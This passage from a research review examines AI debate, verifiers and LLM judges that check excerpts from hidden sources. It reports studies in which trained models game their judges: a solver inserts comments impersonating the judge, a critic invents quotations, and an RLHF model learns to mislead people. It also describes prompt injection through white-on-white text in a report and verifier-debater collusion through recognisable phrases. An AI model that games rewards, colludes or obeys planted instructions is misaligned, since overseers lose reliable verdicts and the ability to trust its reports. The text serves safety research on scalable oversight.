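*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines a task closer to spotting a missing placebo figure. AI judges compared the transcript of a medical consultation with a note summarising it. The researchers had removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. Eight versions of the judge distinguished a flawed note from its intact version 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Random guessing would score 50%.

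Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text for the model to check. Rewording the question and taking votes didn't help enough to be useful. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better. A multi-step program that did this caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. A single long prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both failed if the note restated the missing fact elsewhere. The lead author works for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, but the results don't make such tools look good.

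A verifier could likewise list everything in the trial report about blood pressure, then check whether the debater mentioned each point. A medical note should contain most of the important facts from a consultation, but a 250-character excerpt leaves out nearly everything in a long report, so the verifier would also have to decide which omissions matter.

### What a verifier's flag is worth

A verifier that makes mistakes can still be useful if the judge knows how often it makes them. Suppose 20% of excerpts are misleading, and the verifier flags 80% of those and 10% of the fair ones. Out of 100 excerpts, it will flag 16 of the 20 misleading ones and eight of the 80 fair ones. So 16 of the 24 flagged excerpts, or 67%, are misleading, compared with four of the 76 unflagged ones, or about 5%.

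The next table repeats this calculation with the error rates that Xu and Fox and colleagues measured. Those rates come from other tasks, so the results only illustrate how useful a verifier with similar weaknesses would be. The assumed share of misleading excerpts is 20% in every row.

| Verifier | Misleading excerpts caught | Fair excerpts flagged | Chance that a flagged excerpt misleads | Chance that an unflagged excerpt misleads |
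|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Xu's check for mixed evidence | 46% | 21% | 35% | 15% |
| Fox and colleagues' program | 24.6% | 2.7% | 69% | 16% |
| Fox and colleagues' single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 60% | 14% |

Fox and colleagues' program gives flags as informative as those in the invented example. But when any of the three measured verifiers raises no flag, the judge's suspicion should fall only from 20% to about 15%. A judge who took "no problem found" as proof of fairness would be making a serious mistake.

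Someone who can read the source can estimate these rates by planting excerpts they already know to be misleading or fair. For example, an auditor could write 100 of each and mix them in with the real excerpts. If the verifier flagged 80 of the planted misleading excerpts and ten of the planted fair ones, the auditor would estimate the rates at 80% and 10%, as in the invented example. With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87% and from 6% to 17%.

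The auditor can then estimate how many of the real excerpts mislead. If the verifier flags a share f of them, catches a share s of misleading excerpts and flags a share a of fair ones, the share that mislead is

(f − a)/(s − a).

A verifier with s = 0.8 and a = 0.1 that flags 24% of real excerpts implies that 20% of them are misleading.

Planted excerpts give a reliable estimate of a verifier's catch rate only if they are as hard to catch as the real ones. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness* describes a verifier set to catch 90% of planted bad citations, each of which paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. The verifier caught only 37% of a harder set of claims that people had labelled as unsupported. If 20% of real excerpts were misleading, and the verifier caught 37% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the fair ones, it would flag 15.4% of all excerpts.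 An auditor who assumed a 90% catch rate would conclude that only 7% were misleading. The judge would then think that an unflagged excerpt had a 1% chance of being misleading, when the real chance was 15%.

Realistic faults are hard to plant. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from 126 notes, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. For excerpts, the auditor should plant several kinds of fault, such as a cut qualifier, a missing next sentence and the omission of contrary evidence in a distant appendix. The auditor should calculate a separate detection rate for each kind, because a verifier might catch nearly all the cut qualifiers but hardly any of the omitted appendix evidence.

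### One more party the judge cannot check

The judge can't check the verifier against the source, just as they couldn't check the debater. *AtomCite* (2026), which tests a tool for correcting page citations in business and legal documents, acknowledges that a citation verifier is "itself an authority" and can delete truthful content by mistake. In a debate, a verifier that wrongly flags a citation could make an honest debater lose.

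The judge can check a flag if the verifier has to quote the passage behind it. A verifier that flags the 9 mmHg sentence would return the placebo sentence, the quotation tool would confirm that it is in the report, and the judge could see why it matters. But a verifier that finds nothing wrong has no passage to return, so the judge gets the same "no contrary passage found" whether the verifier searched well, badly or not at all.

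A second verifier helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If two verifiers each miss 20% of misleading excerpts, both will miss a given one 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if they always miss the same excerpts. The votes of Xu's panel fell between these extremes. In 14 of the 27 one-sided verdicts with complete voting records, all three models made the same mistake. In the other 13, two models outvoted a third that had declined to take a side.

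The judge could therefore act on any single objection instead of requiring a majority. When Xu had the panel report conflict if any of its members did, one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence fell from 18.7% to 10.0%. But accuracy on claims with clear evidence also fell, from 78% to 67%.

A verifier might also collude with a debater by hiding mistakes it has noticed. This could happen if the two are copies of one model, or if one developer trained both and profits from favourable verdicts. They wouldn't need a secret channel, because the debater could use a phrase that the verifier recognises, much as Merlin and Arthur developed a private code out of genuine census entries.

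The judge can make it harder for a verifier to favour one debater by using a verifier from another developer and having a separate program restate the debater's claims in neutral words. The verifier's developer should reward it for accuracy on planted excerpts and never for who wins the debate. An auditor can also submit identical planted excerpts under different debaters' names and check whether the verifier's verdicts favour one of them. However, a verifier that could recognise planted excerpts might be accurate and impartial only on those.

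The source may also contain instructions to the verifier. The drug's manufacturer could add a line to its report, in white type on a white page, telling AI systems to confirm that every quotation is fair. A language model receives both the report and its real instructions as text, so it may follow the hidden line instead. A Merkle proof does not protect against this, because the hidden line is part of the report.

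A custodian could filter out hidden instructions by giving the verifier only the text that a human reader would see, but a visible instruction in an appendix might manipulate the verifier just as well. Splitting the report among several copies of the verifier would stop one hidden line from affecting all of them, but no copy would then have both page 4 and page 31 and notice that their figures come from different studies. An auditor should at least plant such instructions in test documents and measure how often the verifier follows them.

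### Reading a confidential source in a sealed environment

If the trial report is confidential, the hospital may not want to send it to a verifier. People who don't trust each other but need to compute something from private data have usually relied on an intermediary they all trust, or on cryptography that reveals only the result. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, argues that a capable AI model could be the intermediary for tasks that cryptography can't yet handle. It proposes *Trusted Capable Model Environments*, which limit the model's inputs and outputs, explicitly control where information can flow, and keep no memory of what the model has read.

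For the trial report, such an environment could work as follows.

1. The hospital loads the report, and the environment checks it against the hash or Merkle root that the hospital published earlier.
2. The debaters submit their claims and excerpts in a fixed format.
3. The model reads the report and returns "fair", "misleading" or "cannot tell" for each excerpt.
4. The environment releases these verdicts and erases everything else.

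One-word verdicts can leak private information, just as a custodian's yes-or-no answers can. A debater might submit a "claim" that tells the model to answer "misleading" if patient 12 had diabetes. The environment therefore has to restrict what debaters can submit, how many checks they can request, and what the model can say.

Secrecy also removes the best check on a flag, because the model can't show the judge the sentence that prompted it. The model could instead release the sentence's position in the Merkle tree. The hospital might then agree to disclose that one sentence, or let a person with clearance read it and check whether it changes the meaning of the excerpt.

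Both sides also need proof that the environment is running the agreed model with the agreed instructions. Otherwise, a hospital that controlled the machine could substitute a verifier that favoured its side. Cryptography can show that the agreed verifier read the right report, but the verifier may still have misread it. An auditor without access to the report could measure the verifier's error rates only on other documents, such as published trial reports, and those rates might not apply to the hospital's report.

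## Judges' errors and debaters trained on their verdicts

The judge still has to reach a verdict after reading a verifier's report, and developers can use that verdict to train the debaters. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many answers, each gets a score, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. If the score is the judge's verdict, a debater learns to select and frame evidence in whatever way wins debates.

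Training a debater on a judge's verdicts can turn a small weakness in the judge into a habit of the debater. Suppose a lone adviser defends the false claim that the drug beats placebo. The judge accepts the claim 30% of the time if the adviser quotes the placebo figure and 50% of the time if the adviser leaves it out. At first the adviser leaves it out of only 1% of its arguments, so the judge accepts the claim 30.2% of the time, and a test of the judge would barely reveal the problem. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the odds of a habit by e^(ηΔ), where Δ is the extra reward the habit earns and η is the size of the training step. If Δ is 0.2 (50% minus 30%) and η is 0.5, the adviser leaves out the figure in 60% of its arguments after 50 updates and in 99.6% after 100. The judge then accepts the false claim about half the time, even though the way it judges has not changed.

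Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring higher by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Neither the developer nor the model has to intend it. An opponent can remove the advantage of the omission by quoting the placebo figure, but the same judge also rewards the opponent, so the opponent can learn to exploit the judge too.

### Judges who expect the answer to be right

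A judge who already believes an answer may read new evidence as support for it, a tendency called confirmation bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this by telling people that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered once alone and again after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without outside sources to check its claims. The model's answer was right on three of the four questions. Talking to it raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with it.

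Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did. They were also right more often when the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

In the second study, which gave people access to sources, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. The freelancers first saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. After their research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even on questions where it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Half of the freelancers also had a list of AI-written questions to research, which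 didn't help.

The researchers suspect that people trusted the whole answer more whenever they confirmed any part of it. A judge could make the same mistake with a verified quotation. A judge who confirms that patients on the drug had a mean fall of 9 mmHg still doesn't know how patients on placebo did, but may be more willing to believe that the drug works.

Seeing GPT-4's answer may not have caused the rise in confidence. Ten people who did the research without any AI answer were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may be ones on which web pages mislead people too. Still, it seems sensible not to tell a judge which answer the AI system prefers, though Recchia and colleagues warn that this may not be enough because judges can often guess it.

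### Correcting a false belief through debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether a debate can correct a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. The debaters argued from what the model already knew, not from a hidden source, and the judges saw only the arguments.

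The team ran five experiments with 507 people in total, and chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person judged a single session. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate, including for AI judges given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
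| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve. There is better support for the finding that people changed their minds in the right direction after a debate.

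The paper's title is stronger than its results for AI judges, since one model improved significantly and most of the others barely changed. These models probably had many of the facts already, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues also told models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Among judges assigned a false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the instructions were both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to give it up for good reasons, so a judge that kept its assigned belief may only have been following instructions.

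In the experiments by Khan's team, by contrast, debate helped an AI judge a lot when the story was hidden from it. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and less when the judge must abandon a belief. If so, an AI judge could make good use of a placebo figure quoted from a report it has never seen, but might do much worse if it had learned from other texts that the drug works.

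Combining the verdicts of groups of people after a debate, with confident votes counting for more, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing to the gains from the debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the reverse pattern. However, the debaters were the same throughout, so the experiments can't show whether debaters trained to win a mixed panel's votes would find it harder to exploit.

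### Early experiments with training

The usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot trains on its predictions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what this does to a lone adviser. Without being told to mislead, Llama 2 7B, a small open model, chose one of two answers to questions about the QuALITY stories and argued for its choice.

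Thirty-five people then judged its answers. They could see the whole story but had only three minutes per question, far too little time to read it carefully. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts from Khan's experiments and the other on general chatbot ratings.

| Reward model | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on story questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
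| General chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |

These rates cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Its accuracy barely improved, so people approved of it more without good reason. The model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the model's arguments contradicted themselves less often. The model also picked out genuine fragments of the story that seemed to support a wrong answer, and people found this hard to catch even when they checked the text.

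Wen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for correct answers, and it misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward was the main reason people were misled.

Two other early projects trained debaters that could read a story the judge couldn't. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained models based on Claude 2 to write one argument for each answer, with software marking which quotations were genuine. Neither side saw the other's argument, so each could only anticipate objections. The winning argument earned a reward equal to the judge's margin in its favour, and the losing argument lost the same amount. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

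On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the gain didn't come from learning to guess answers from the wording of the questions. But because the judge was improving along with the debaters, the experiment doesn't rule out that the debaters also became better at deceiving a judge that is no longer learning.

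In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. As a judge, the standard version of GPT-4-Turbo sided with consultants 72% of the time, though half of them were wrong, so the team first trained it on human verdicts from earlier experiments. They then had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, write pairs of speeches for the same side of a debate. For each speech, they estimated how confident the judge would end up in that side, and they trained the model towards the speech with the higher estimate. They didn't use the correct answers to train the debaters.

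As this training made debaters better at winning, judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, a highly significant difference. Training lone consultants to persuade the judge produced no such gain. The debate experiment used a small model and a limited amount of training, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

### Debate as a reward in 2026

The newer experiments use much more capable models, but their judges can see the whole problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether a critic would help a weak judge label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, and no model had to defend an answer it considered false. The researchers didn't train any of the models and measured only how good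 a training signal the verdicts would be.

The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, reducing the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting wrong answers is particularly harmful in training because it rewards faulty reasoning, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the work much less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's view as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, it is easy to test whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does and whether the judge still checks the work after hearing from it.

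Training both sides against a fixed judge is a harder test. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) does this with competition-style maths problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of protocols, which is a separate study.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging the votes reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of mistakes the judge makes every time. The correct answers were used only to measure the training.

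Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a nonexistent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak. A developer without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that peaks and then declines is dangerous to use.

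This success depended on restricting the players. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, which worked but could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrict them.

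Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to object only to important flaws. This critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it had learned the same nitpicking as a critic prompted to attack.

The paper also describes concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier maths problems. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections and the hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest this may be because the model could already solve most of the problems, which led Wells's team to weaken it artificially. It is too early to say which result is more typical.

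### What changes when the source is hidden

The training experiments differ in what the judge could check.

| Work | What the judge could see | What the researchers trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The whole story, for three minutes | A lone adviser | People accepted more wrong answers |
| Radhakrishnan | Arguments with marked quotations | Debaters and judge | Judge accuracy rose by 4.6 points |
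| Arnesen and colleagues | Arguments with marked quotations | Debaters, after preparing the judge | Judge accuracy rose by 4 points |
| Elasky and colleagues | The whole problem and answer | Nothing | Better verdicts in three of five pairings |
| Kenton and colleagues | The whole problem and solution | Solver and critic | Less reward hacking than without a critic |

None of these studies combines a hidden source with long training of a strong recent model. The gains with hidden stories came from small or old models, and the evidence about reward hacking in debate comes from maths.

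A judge who sees a maths problem can redo a disputed step, but one who has only excerpts can't look up whether a trial was too small. In the version of the maths experiments closest to the second case, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. This judge became unreliable sooner. The critic learned to bluff, routinely inventing quotations from a solution in plain view, and the judge was easily swayed.

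If the source were a trial report hidden from the judge, a quotation checker would catch the same critic's invented quotations. But training would then favour the next most successful tactic, which might be quoting a genuine sentence without its context. Word limits could also be used here, but they would have a drawback that they don't have in the maths experiments, because shorter quotations are easier to take out of context.

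Training may also change the value of replies. Experiments with untrained debaters mostly found that replies added little. But when Kenton and colleagues let the solver answer the trained critic, the weakened judge stayed reliable for longer, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached under the normal judge. The solver also used capital letters and accusations in its replies, so the improvement didn't come from a more civil debate. Replies are probably more useful against debaters who have learned to bluff.

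A developer can't detect reward hacking from the reward alone, because the reward rises whether the debater is improving or cheating. Kenton and colleagues could compare verdicts with known answers. For confidential reports, someone with access to them would have to answer a sample of the questions during training and check that the judge's accuracy on that sample wasn't falling.

### Whether stronger debaters help the truth

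Khan's team found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but it made debaters more persuasive by using better models and picking the best of up to 32 drafts, without training them. This is much weaker optimisation than training. If a deceptive trick appears in one draft out of 1,000, a set of 32 drafts will contain it only about 3% of the time, however well it works. Training can make the same trick appear in nearly every argument, as happened with the impersonations.

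The result also comes mostly from debates between equals. Khan's team and Arnesen's team both measured judge accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, so any gain in skill went to both sides. Suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing the correct answer are t + h − d, where t is the advantage of defending the correct answer, h is the honest debater's skill and d is the dishonest debater's skill. If t is 2, the judge is right 88% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, 73% when the dishonest one is ahead by one unit, and 50% when it is ahead by two. Radhakrishnan's results fit this pattern. Judge accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' overall strength, but it suffered badly when one side was stronger than the other.

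Hard training might well help the dishonest side more. Khan's untrained debaters often conceded when defending a false answer, but the maths critic stopped doing so once conceding lowered its reward. Honest arguments about a document may also have limited room to improve. A debater who has quoted the placebo figure and explained it clearly can do little more, while an opponent can keep searching for phrases that the judge happens to believe.

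Models can also find it hard to learn truthful persuasion. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to recognise correct solutions well when they trained it as a judge. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

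One of their results suggests the opposite. When they told the solver to give wrong answers and trained it as before, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. But that solver was free to change its answer, while a debater who must argue that the drug beats placebo can only get better at arguing it. A protocol that lets systems choose their answers may therefore be safer to train on than one that assigns them.

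Kenton and colleagues call their misleading instructions a relatively mild test. A tougher test would train the dishonest debater on a hidden source, keep the honest debater and the judge fixed, and measure how far the judge's accuracy falls.
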